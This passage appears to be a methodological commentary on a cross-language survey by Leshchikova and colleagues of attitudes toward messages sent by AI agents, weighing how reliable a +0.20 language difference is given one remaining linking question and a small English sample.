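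This is good practice, and any developer with a short questionnaire and two groups could follow it. Leshchikova and colleagues suggest that sending an agent is a private decision about saving time, while dealing with someone else's agent involves norms of politeness and authenticity, which vary more between cultures. They present this only as a hypothesis, because the translated options may have had a different emotional force and people chose the language themselves.

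The estimate of +0.20 is less secure than the procedure. With 212 complete English responses, sampling error alone gives a margin of at least 0.13 either way. Only three questions measured this attitude, and after two of them received separate values for each language, only the question about group chats with agents still linked the languages. The convention is to have at least two such questions. If the English version of the remaining question was also slightly easier to endorse, some or all of the +0.20 could be bias. The small English sample also makes a biased question harder to detect.

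Leshchikova and colleagues recommend testing the questions in every new market and setting separate cut-offs in each one for deciding who should receive messages from agents. To set those cut-offs reliably, a developer would need more questions about receiving such messages and more respondents in each language.
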